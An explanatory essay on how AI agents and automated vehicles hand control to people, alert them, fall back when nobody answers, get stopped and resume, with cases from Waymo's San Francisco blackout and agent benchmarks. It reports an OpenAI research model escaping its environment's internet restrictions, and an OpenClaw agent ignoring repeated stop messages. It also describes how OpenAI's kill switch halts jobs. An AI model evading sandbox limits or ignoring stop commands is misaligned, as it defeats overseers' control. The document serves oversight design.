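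After a severe failure, the car may start the last step immediately. Once it has stopped, it can't move off without the driver, who can't switch the system back on until they have restarted the engine.

Ten seconds is a little more than 8.65 seconds, the sum of the review's two averages. But the regulation requires the car to deal with sudden danger by itself, braking or swerving if something is blocking the lane. At 130 km/h, its sensors must have a forward range of at least 150 metres, a distance the car covers in about four seconds. For events it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to send the request early enough that it can stop before reaching them even if the driver never responds.

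Under the regulation, when a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only if it also confirms that he is attentive, for example because he is looking mainly at the road ahead or at a mirror. He can also take over by overriding the steering, or by braking or accelerating while he holds the wheel. The car also monitors him before any request. If it has not detected at least two signs that he is available, such as blinking and a head movement, in the past 30 seconds, it warns him, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it sends a takeover request. These checks are better than checking only for hands on the wheel, but a camera can establish where someone is looking, not whether he has understood what he sees.

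The timings appear to have stayed the same since 2023. *UN R157* (2022), on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, lists four later supplements up to June 2025, on matters such as data records, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises a proposal from April 2026 about what national authorities tell each other before they approve a car.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved broader rules for automated driving in June 2026. One of the two instruments, numbered 185 in draft, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months, unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The drafting history in GlobalAutoRegs'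 *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes an approach that relies less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the manufacturer must supply.

The new rules distinguish systems that need someone ready to take over from those that don't. For the first kind, the car must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, according to Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle security company. The drafting group also accepted a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), to specify where a ready driver should have looked, including the windscreen, mirrors, side windows and instruments. A glance at one of these may not be enough, depending on the situation.

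### What a handover must carry

A manager who takes over from an agent sees only what the agent shows her, whereas a driver who looks up can see most of what he needs through the windscreen. Suppose the agent has taken "inactive" to mean no login in 90 days and has moved the first 50 of the 9,000 accounts on its list to the bin. It stops when it finds that another customer on the list ordered by phone yesterday. The software empties the bin at 6 pm, and only an administrator, such as the manager, can take accounts out of it.

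A person taking over from an AI agent needs to know what the agent thought the goal was, what it has done, what it is unsure of, what is urgent and who has control now. Pilots use a spoken procedure to establish who has control. In the American version, the pilot who is flying says "You have the flight controls". The other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to confirm that the other pilot has them. The first pilot keeps flying until he hears the reply, so if it never comes, somebody is still flying the aircraft. On Air France 447, one co-pilot announced that he was taking control, and the other took it back almost at once without announcing it.

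When hospital doctors change shifts, many use a checklist called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what she has heard, which is a form of read-back.

A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2014) tested the I-PASS handover programme in the children's wards of nine North American hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable harm to patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 (30%). Spoken handovers between doctors took no longer than before, about two and a half minutes per patient. The researchers compared each hospital before and after the change instead of assigning hospitals at random, so other improvements at the same time could explain part of the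 result. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. Errors fell significantly in only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, role-play and observation of real handovers, so a company that copied only the checklist would probably see a smaller improvement.

| What to pass on | In I-PASS | From the account agent |
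|---|---|---|
| What is urgent | Illness severity | The bin empties at 6 pm |
| The goal as understood | No separate item | "Clear out inactive accounts", read as no login in 90 days |
| What has been done | Patient summary | 50 accounts in the bin, 8,950 untouched |
| What is in doubt | Situation awareness and contingency plans | A customer on the list ordered yesterday |
| Who does what now | Action list, then the receiver's synthesis | The manager rescues the 50, and the agent does nothing more |

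I-PASS probably has no item for the goal because two doctors on a ward seldom disagree about it. An agent is most likely to be wrong about the goal, so its handover should include the manager's exact words as well as its own reading of them.

### When the agent hands over to staff

Sometimes an agent passes the task to someone who never spoke to the user. *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, describes such a test in September 2026. Muse can phone American businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote, but some businesses hung up when they heard an AI. Meta therefore let the agent hand calls to human contractors, and enabled this for half of its employees.

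According to an internal post, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. That is higher than the rate for AI calls, for which the report has no exact figure. But a successful call may not get the user what she wanted. If Muse misunderstands which day she means and gives a contractor only the wrong day, the contractor will book that day without making any mistake on the call.

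Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* describes Google's Duplex, which was also designed to use people, signalling a human operator when it recognised that it couldn't complete a phone call. In 2019 Google said that roughly a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human voice and that people had to step in on 15% of the others, which leaves about 64% that the software handled alone. Like the driver, an operator who joins a call halfway must catch up, and she must do it while someone waits on the line. Muse's contractors placed the call themselves, so they could read the request first. An agent that has doubts about a call should likewise hand it over before dialling.

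Passing on context also puts users' privacy at risk. According to The Business Times, one Meta employee warned that a single bug could expose users' private details to the contractors. Another asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill and learned from the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call. A vice-president admitted that starting the test without proper disclosures had been "a miss" and said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. A spokesperson called the employees' response overwhelmingly positive and said Meta would release the feature only with proper disclosures.

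The missing disclosure was itself likely to cause a breakdown of understanding, because a user who believes that only software will handle a call may let it use details she would not give a stranger.

How much private information the agent has to share depends on the errand. A caller needs only a first name and a time to book a haircut, but to argue about an internet bill she needs the customer's full name and account number, and perhaps the answer to a security question. The agent can share less by passing on only its conclusions, such as "Thursday after 4, or Friday morning" instead of the user's calendar, but then the caller can't tell if the agent misread the calendar. Sending the user's original request along with the conclusion is a reasonable compromise, because a sentence like "get me a haircut before the wedding" reveals much less than a calendar and still lets the caller ask when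 the wedding is.

Handing control back to the user avoids most of this problem, since she already knows her own details. According to Shivam, OpenAI designed its Operator agent to do this when it met a challenge it couldn't resolve. The user then has to do work she wanted to avoid, but handing over control is usually the better choice for anything that involves passwords or payments. If the account agent can't reach the manager and has to alert an outside support desk, it should send the rule and the number of accounts but not the customers' names.

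### A bad alert and a good one

It is 2 pm, and the account agent has just stopped. A typical alert from such a system might read:

> The inactive account clean-up is paused because of an anomaly in batch 2 (confidence 0.41). Please review the log and confirm to continue.

The manager will probably press "confirm", which is the wrong action but the only one offered. The message repeats her own word "inactive", so she has no reason to suspect a different meaning. "Anomaly" could mean anything, and she can't act on a confidence of 0.41. The message omits that 50 accounts are in the bin and that she has four hours to restore them. "Paused" leaves unclear whether the agent will start again by itself.

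A better alert would be:

> **At 6 pm today, 50 customer accounts will be permanently deleted, maybe by mistake. I can't restore them, but you can.** You can choose "I'll restore them" or "Send this to IT". You asked me to "clear out inactive accounts". I took that to mean the 9,000 accounts with no login in the past 90 days. One of those customers ordered by phone yesterday, so I may have the wrong rule. I have moved 50 accounts to the bin and stopped. I won't touch the other 8,950 unless you tell me to. Which accounts did you mean? You can answer that later.

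The alert starts with the number and the irreversible action, as a good read-back does, and adds the deadline, because the manager may read no further on her phone. The urgent decision comes before the question about meaning, which she can answer after her meeting. The alert also states the doubt in words she can check against what she knows. Seeing the rule, she may well realise that she meant closed accounts.

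The timing is calculated as it is in a car. If she needs ten minutes to read the message, find the bin and restore the accounts, an alert at 2 pm leaves a buffer of almost four hours, so she could sit through most meetings and still act in time. An alert at 5.45 would leave her only five minutes to spare, and she might restore the wrong things in a hurry. The agent should also send urgent messages through a channel she will notice, such as a phone notification with a sound. It should use that channel only for urgent messages, since alarm fatigue from frequent use would soon make her ignore it.

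Pressing "I'll restore them" resembles the second pilot's reply. Until she presses it, the agent should assume nobody is dealing with the accounts and keep trying to reach someone. But pressing the button, like putting a hand on the wheel, doesn't prove that she has taken over. She may press it in the lift, intending to restore the accounts at her desk, and then forget. Just as the pilot who gives up control looks to check that the other pilot has it, the agent can check the bin at 4 pm and alert her again if the 50 accounts are still there.

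## What the system does when nobody answers

At 4 pm the 50 accounts are still in the bin, and the agent has received no reply from the manager. She may not have seen the alert, or she may have pressed "I'll restore them" where her phone had no signal. The agent can't tell which happened, and the software will empty the bin at 6 pm either way. The agent can send the alert again, but it also needs a rule for what to do if no reply arrives.

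### Why another confirmation doesn't settle it

The coordinated attack problem, a standard puzzle in computer science, shows that a better exchange of messages can't remove the need for such a rule. Two generals have camped on opposite sides of an enemy town. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

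General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether it arrived, so he won't move until he hears back. B replies "agreed", but B doesn't know whether his reply arrived, and if it didn't, A will stay in camp. B therefore wants A to confirm the reply. If A does, A won't know whether the confirmation arrived.

Suppose the generals had a plan that never let either of them attack alone and that sometimes led both to attack.

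1. Take all the cases in which both attack, and pick the one in which the fewest messages arrived.
2. Look at the last message to arrive. Its sender, say B, hears nothing more, so he can't tell whether it got through. He attacks either way.
3. Now let the enemy capture that messenger and any who follow. B still attacks, and because the plan never lets him attack alone, A must attack too.
4. Both have now attacked after one message fewer, although step 1 picked the case with the fewest. The only way out is that the fewest was zero to begin with.
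5. In that case both attack even when no message arrives, so the messages had nothing to do with their decision.

The argument shows that the generals can't be certain, but they can still make failure rare. If the enemy catches one messenger in ten and A sends three, B will hear nothing only one time in a thousand. A can then accept that risk and attack without waiting for a reply. One side has to stop waiting and follow a default, and the system's designer can assign that role to the side whose mistake would do less harm.

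The agent should delete accounts only after an approval reaches it, and the manager should assume the accounts still exist until a report reaches her. If the approval gets lost, the agent deletes nothing, and the missing report prompts her to ask. If the report gets lost, she won't know the accounts are gone and will probably approve the job again, so a second approval has to be harmless. Approving "list 17, 400 accounts" twice is harmless because those accounts are already gone, but approving "delete the inactive accounts" twice could delete accounts that became inactive in the meantime. Approvals should also expire after a day or so, in case a mail server delivers one a week late.

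### Silence as a signal

A default is more dependable if losing contact triggers it automatically. A train driver has to keep a dead-man's handle or pedal pressed while the train is moving, and letting go applies the brakes. This works even if the driver has collapsed and can't send a message. The closed circuit in railway signalling works in a similar way.

A dead man's handle or pedal, which brakes the train when released, can be held in place by a heavy weight as well as by an alert driver. In 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack, and the weight of his legs kept the pedal in place. The train left the track on a bend, and seven people died, including the driver. To guard against this, many trains also have a vigilance device, which applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button or moves a control every so often.

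Software engineers use a heartbeat, a signal that one program sends to another at regular intervals. If the signal stops, the receiving program starts the fallback. Suppose the account agent sends a heartbeat every ten seconds to a small separate program, which withdraws the agent's access to the customer database when the heartbeats stop. The designer has to decide how many heartbeats in a row must be missed before the program acts. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, a program that reacts to a single missing heartbeat will cut the agent off by mistake about 86 times a day. If it waits for three in a row, it will do so about once in four months, but an agent that really has lost contact can keep its access for up to 30 seconds. Real networks tend to lose several messages together, so false alarms under the three-heartbeat rule would be more common than this.

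Like the closed circuit, a heartbeat can't detect a misunderstanding, because it shows only that a program is running and connected. But it limits how long an agent can act on a misunderstanding after people have lost contact with it.

The manager's permission to delete can also lapse after 30 minutes unless she renews it, so one click doesn't let the agent keep deleting all night. Each request to renew should show the total deleted so far.

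### Stopping, returning or carrying on

Designers also have to choose the default action itself, and cars, drones and airliners do quite different things.

| Vehicle | What it does when contact fails | How others know what to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Brings itself to a minimal risk condition, normally a stop | Other drivers see a stopped car |
| Drone | Typically flies back to where it took off, or follows a route set in advance | The operator chose the route or landing place |
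| Aircraft in cloud without a radio | Continues on the last agreed route | Controllers know the route and keep other aircraft clear |

The standard definition of a minimal risk condition, from the engineering body SAE, is "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The driving that gets the car there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. For example, a car under UN Regulation 157 brakes to a standstill when its driver has ignored a takeover request.

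A camera drone that loses its controller's signal usually waits a few seconds, climbs to a preset height, flies home and lands. The operator can often set it to hover or land on the spot instead. Returning home depends on old information. If the operator set the height below the roof of a nearby building, the drone may fly into it, and if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, it may come down in the water. Operators of large drones plan a lost-link route in advance so that air traffic controllers know where the drone will go.

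Airline pilots can't stop in mid-air, and turning back would send them towards aircraft that controllers have placed behind them. American rules for radio failure therefore make the pilot's actions predictable. A pilot who can fly by sight does so and lands as soon as is practicable. In cloud, he follows the last route the controller assigned. He flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the one he was told to expect, and the lowest permitted for instrument flight on that stretch. He also sets his transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, to a code that means his radio has failed. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of his way without talking to him because, as in the generals' puzzle, both sides agreed beforehand what to do.

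Stopping a car is a poor default in some places too. Several of the researchers on Brettin and colleagues' paper had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. This was unsafe under their assumptions. Brettin and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition may still be riskier than people should accept, in which case it isn't a safe state. If a car stops without analysing its surroundings, it can end up somewhere safe only by luck.

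Brettin and colleagues give the example of an automated car that reaches a construction site it can't handle and calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't steer the car and its own software can't cope with the site, so neither can bring it to a sensible stop. Many operators now decide where to allow remote driving based on network quality. Brettin and colleagues propose checking instead whether the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself at every point on the route.

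An agent's designer can apply the same test to each job. An agent that moves accounts from one database to another should start only if it could finish or back out from any point without help. The account agent failed this test at the start, because it could put accounts in the bin but couldn't take them out.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waiting for a person can be a bad fallback when many machines do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing (Waymo, 2026) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, then waits for an answer, which usually comes promptly.

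The times below come from that filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote on behalf of the city's emergency services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
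| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:28 pm | City staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a street near another fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service and sends cars to park or return to their depots |
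| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post written three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. In the filing, the company said that 829 cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a category the regulator uses for stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The 1,593 figure counts stops, about two per car, but news reports such as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described it as 1,500 stuck cars.

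Waymo said that some of the stops had other causes, such as a car waiting behind traffic, and that the total number of stops doesn't measure its cars' effect on the roads. The city can't check this, because it has no data on where the cars stopped or for how long. Its own records show 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A public transport vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes behind a stuck car. SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents, because staff were too busy to write them down, but it admits that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

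Waymo attributes the stuck cars mainly to the spike in requests. A small excess over what remote workers can handle is enough to cause long delays. Suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute. They keep up with 19 a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait seven and a half minutes. The waiting cars block the street, and other cars get stuck behind them.

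Each request may have been reasonable by itself. A few seconds' wait does little harm compared with a crash, so weighing the two would favour asking. But the cars' uncertainty had one cause, so they all sent requests in the same few hours, and the wait for each answer grew with the number of requests in the queue. Waymo says it introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. In March 2026 it told city supervisors that 70 remote workers handled requests from about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED.

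*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection to the remote workers. Waymo later attributed the problem mainly to the backlog, which is in some ways more worrying, since the cars were stuck even though people could still reach them. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Axios that the event was not rare, because California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and called it a preview of an earthquake.

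In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith criticises the fallback itself. He has long argued that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. He writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at level 3 of the SAE scale, which allows a car to depend on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't. He also suspects that the industry is bad at sorting and queuing requests for help. Some of the stuck cars were blocking each other, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats every car separately.

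Smith's objection to the fallback seems right. Waymo's cars already had a sound rule for dark signals and had followed it thousands of times that day, but they had no limit on how long to wait for a confirmation before following the rule anyway or pulling over.

Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which alerts every car there to the power cut and reduces requests for help. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that the company has started ranking problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. These measures should prevent a repeat of that evening, because one answer about the blackout now serves the whole fleet. But none of the changes in Waymo's filing limits how long a car may wait in a lane for an answer, so a surge of requests with a different cause could have the same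 effect.

At a conference with the regulator on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published the figures three weeks later. California has also tightened its rules, requiring companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and allowing emergency officials to issue electronic orders that put an area off limits, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

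After the blackout, intersections without working lights continued to cause trouble when police directed traffic by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars for a software update in November 2026, partly because of how they handled manually controlled intersections.

Office agents can produce the same kind of surge. If 200 agents rely on one retention policy file and somebody deletes it, all 200 may send the manager the same question within a minute. The software should combine these into a single question and apply her answer to every agent. Until she answers, each agent needs something safe to do.

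### Fallbacks for a software agent

A software agent has more choices than a car because it can give up some of its powers and keep others. In its guidance on designing AI products, Microsoft recommends switching to a simpler system or to a person once the AI is too uncertain to act, and warns that the switch often comes too late or without a clear signal. An agent that can change things has five main fallbacks, listed here from mildest to most drastic.

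| Fallback | What the agent may still do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions only | Suspend accounts, write drafts | A reversible step turns permanent after a while |
| Read-only | Look things up, prepare lists, answer questions | Work that depends on the agent's changes falls behind |
| Pause | Keep its place in the task and wait | It leaves a job half done |
| Roll back | Undo its own recent changes | It overwrites what other people have done since |
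| Shut down | Nothing | It can no longer explain or clean up what it did |

The agent should choose the mildest fallback that removes the danger. If it doubts only the word "inactive", it can stop deleting and still answer customers' questions. If it might be working from the wrong database, its answers could be wrong too, so it should pause. Rolling back is itself an action and can do damage. If the agent restores yesterday's copy of the whole database to recover 50 accounts, it erases every order placed today. It should undo only its own changes, one by one, and leave alone any record that somebody else has edited since.

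A pause won't save the 50 accounts in the bin, and if the IT department doesn't answer either, the company will lose them. The company could have guarded against this before the job began by letting the agent restore anything it had put in the bin, or by setting the bin to empty only after a person approves.

If the agent had permission to restore its own deletions, it would have a good default. Suppose restoring the accounts takes 10 minutes and the agent allows another 20 in case something fails. It should then start by 5:30 pm, and its 2 pm alert can end with "If I don't hear from you by 5:30, I'll restore the 50 accounts." The manager then knows what the agent will do if she doesn't reply, just as a controller knows where a pilot without a radio will fly. If she did want some of the accounts gone, she can delete them the next day.

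The opposite default, "I'll delete them at 5:30 unless you object", uses the same kind of message but treats silence as consent. If the alert never arrived, the company would lose its customers' records. An agent may reasonably use this default for small reversible steps, such as archiving a duplicate file, but should never use it for anything permanent.

The agent can also move to a stricter fallback as time passes. In a long job it might first continue with reversible work, switch to read-only after an hour without an answer, and pause overnight. It should send a short message at each change, so that when the manager returns she doesn't think the agent is still working.

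### Why the stop command belongs outside the conversation

Sometimes the manager needs to act while the agent is still working. She can't rely on typing "stop" into the chat, because the software may hold her message until the agent finishes its current step. The model then has to read the message, interpret it correctly and act on it, and its ability to do so is in doubt if it has already misunderstood her. Yue's OpenClaw agent kept working despite several such messages until she shut down its processes by hand.

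In September 2026, an internal OpenAI research model found a way to reach an external chatbot through a gap in the internet restrictions on its training environment, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. A monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. This caused confusion about whether it should have, and somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

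The company announced a remedy in November. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is one layer of a wider approach that the company set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, which also covers sandboxing and monitoring. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how the halt works:

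1. Each research job gets an identity number from Control Room when it starts.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark it as terminated, and the inference engine refuses all further requests.

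The inference engine enforces permissions, so the model cannot choose whether to obey. Enforcement is not left to the job's own code because researchers change that code often and in many places, while the engine is central and uniform. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself goes down, the engine refuses every request.

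The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction. Most of the September delay came earlier, while people were unsure what should happen, and a faster switch would not have shortened that part. A company also needs to decide in advance who may stop an agent and on what evidence, and anyone with a serious doubt should be able to stop it without asking permission.

Refusing all requests when the stop system fails is a sensible default for research, where interrupting a job mostly just delays the work. It would be a bad default for software that is steering a car, or for the account agent when it is halfway through moving customers between databases.

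Cutting off the model's output may not be enough to stop the account agent. If it deletes accounts one at a time, at 50 a minute, it will delete about 29 during a 35-second delay. But if it has already sent the database a single command to delete all 9,000, the database will keep deleting them after the model's output stops. The manager's stop button should therefore also cancel commands in progress and withdraw the agent's access to the database. It should be on a page the agent can't change and, unlike Yue's chat messages, it should work from her phone.

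### Resuming

The manager's return after a stop restores contact, but that alone isn't enough reason for the agent to resume. It can seem like enough because there is pressure to get going again. The agent paused because it might have misread her, and it might still be misreading her.

The rules for automated cars reflect this distinction. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite an EU regulation under which a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a person, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. An ISO standard requires a person to take part whenever a car resumes driving. Kröger and Brettin found few other details on how to restart. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have stopped, from flash ice to a passenger's behaviour, and warn that a remote operator who has to work out the reason under time pressure is likely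 to make mistakes.

For an agent, the cause may be a misreading from much earlier in the conversation. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a method called Loci for finding it. The method treats each exchange as having left the assistant with an interpretation, which rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects a result, at least one interpretation must have ruled out what she really wanted. Loci gives each interpretation i a score:

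c_i = Σ b(x) · [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here x is something the user might want, and b(x) is its probability after the rejection. The value of ℓ_i(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it rules x out. The score is therefore the total probability of everything the interpretation rules out, which is the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose the manager gave the agent three instructions during the morning: clear out inactive accounts, skip anyone with an unpaid invoice, and include trial accounts. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it misread "inactive" and a 5% chance that it misread each of the other two instructions. The manager looks at the agent's list and writes "no, that's wrong".

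Before she objected, the chance that the agent had read all three correctly was 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 63%. Her objection rules that out and leaves the other 37%. If each instruction has only two possible readings and the errors are independent, the chance that the agent misread "inactive" is now 0.30 / 0.37, or about 81%, and the chance for each of the others is about 14%. The three figures add up to more than 100% because the agent may have made more than one mistake.

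Morosini and colleagues then use two thresholds. If the highest score is low, the assistant keeps all its interpretations. If the score is in the middle, it asks the user to confirm the highest-scoring interpretation. If the score is very high, it drops that interpretation without asking. They measured the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses the assistant made after a failure before it got the right answer.

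| What the assistant did | Guessing game, fixed questions | Guessing game, free conversation | Booking dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started again from nothing | 63.8 | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Checked its interpretations, latest first | 13.8 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Used Loci with both thresholds | 10.0 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

Starting again worked very badly in the guessing games, where the assistant lost everything it had learned and could make new mistakes. In the booking dialogues it was only slightly worse than Loci, because the user could quickly restate the few requirements. A fresh start is fine if the manager has typed one sentence, but after a morning's instructions she would have to remember them all.

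The researchers also asked the assistant's own model to find its mistake. Using Loci's ranking instead reduced the cost of recovery by 41% on average. This may be because whatever caused a model to misread the user also affects how it reviews the conversation, which is a good reason to have separate software, or a person, check the agent's interpretations before it resumes.

The tests were much simpler than office work. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both the assistant and the user in the free conversations, and answers to the checks were always correct. The method also assumes that the user's real wish never changes and is on a known list. If the manager has changed her mind since the morning, Loci will look for a misreading that never happened.

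The thresholds in these tests also minimise the number of exchanges, so the assistant sometimes silently drops an interpretation to avoid asking a question. A wrong guess does more harm when an agent is about to delete records, so even at 81%, it should ask the manager what she meant by "inactive" before it changes anything. She answers that she meant accounts closed more than two years ago.

The agent has to replace the 90-day reading everywhere, not only in the conversation, because that reading has probably spread. It may be in a summary, the agent's stored rules, the script that selects accounts and the list of 9,000. The agent should build a new list from scratch instead of trimming the old one. It also has to deal with the 50 accounts it binned under the old rule. If it took them from its list at random, only about two will be among the 400 she meant. Restoring all 50 is simpler and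 safer than sorting them, because the new list will include those two anyway.

The agent then reads the new plan back to her: "I will permanently delete 400 accounts that customers closed more than two years ago. This cannot be undone." The software should restore the agent's permissions only after she approves, and in stages. The agent first gets read-only access to build the list, then permission to suspend the 400 accounts, and then permission to delete them once a day or two has passed without a complaint. The permission to delete should cover only those 400 accounts, so that the agent can't delete the other 8,600 if it has misread her again.

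## Testing whether the safeguards work

The manager can't tell from ordinary use whether the safeguards would catch the next misunderstanding. A month without alerts may mean that the agent understood every instruction, or that it misunderstood one and nobody noticed. The company can test the safeguards by planting misunderstandings where it already knows the correct interpretation.

### Planting a misunderstanding

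1. Choose a job the agent does correctly when the instruction is complete, such as "delete the accounts that customers closed more than two years ago".
2. Remove or alter one part of the instruction.
3. Keep the original as the answer key, where the agent can't read it.
4. Run the job on a copy of the database, with the usual alerts going to the usual person.
5. Compare the result with the answer key, and run unaltered jobs too, to count false alarms.

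Removing information the agent needs tests different safeguards than replacing it with something wrong. If the tester shortens the instruction to "delete the old accounts", the agent could notice that information is missing and ask for it. If the tester instead puts a wrong definition in the agent's notes, such as "inactive means no login in 90 days", nothing appears to be missing, so another safeguard has to catch the error. That could be a comparison with earlier clear-outs or the manager's reading of the plan.

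*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce many tasks with gaps in their instructions. A language model splits a complete instruction into pieces and estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it. It then deletes a piece or replaces it with vague wording. Vague wording often misleads agents more than a deletion does. (Huang and colleagues built the incomplete tasks in AM-BENCH in a similar way.) Agents then attempt each altered task several times to check that the change matters. Of 233 altered office tasks, agents always failed 146, sometimes succeeded at 54 and reliably filled the gap in 15.

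The remaining 18 had become different but complete tasks, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Pu and colleagues discard these, which is fair because an agent that completes one has done what it was told. A company testing the whole chain should keep some, because managers do leave out conditions without noticing, and a read-back is meant to catch that.

An altered instruction needs a different check, to make sure it doesn't set off an unrelated alarm that would make the detector look better than it is. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 programs and confirmed that the programs' existing tests still passed.

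The test also needs someone to answer the agent's questions. Pu and colleagues use a language model that knows the original instruction and answers only questions about the missing piece. The simulated user in *EA-Bench* (2026) similarly answers only from facts fixed in advance, so that it doesn't give away the solution. Simulated users make tests easy to repeat, but unlike real users, they are always available and reply at once. What the agent believes about the user can also affect how many questions it asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting, and 124 when they told it she was very busy.

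At least some of the tests should therefore go to the real manager on an ordinary working day. She should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. These tests also check whether the alert reaches her and whether her answer changes what the agent does, whereas slipping false accounts into a list tests only her reading.

The tester should let the job continue after a planted error gets through. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten AI models 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before, and never told the models when they had made a mistake. Requests that built on faulty code failed about twice as often as those that built on working code. A test that ended at the first error would have missed these additional failures.

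The software that runs the tests can also fail. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had one AI agent write programs and another write tests for them. A fault in the researchers' own software made 282 valid tests fail on every program, including correct ones, and they found it only because the first agent rejected the complaints. Adding a few cases whose outcome is certain, such as an instruction to delete every customer, would help expose faults like this.

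### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | Planted errors flagged, divided by all planted errors | A detector that flags everything scores 100% |
| Time to detection | From the first action on the misreading to the flag | An average leaves out the errors nobody caught |
| False alarms per task | Alarms on unaltered jobs, divided by the number of those jobs | Short test jobs give fewer chances for an alarm than real ones |
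| Requests answered in time | Answers before the deadline, divided by requests sent | A hurried "confirm" counts as an answer |
| Time to the safe state | From the flag until nothing more changes | Commands already sent to the database may still be running |
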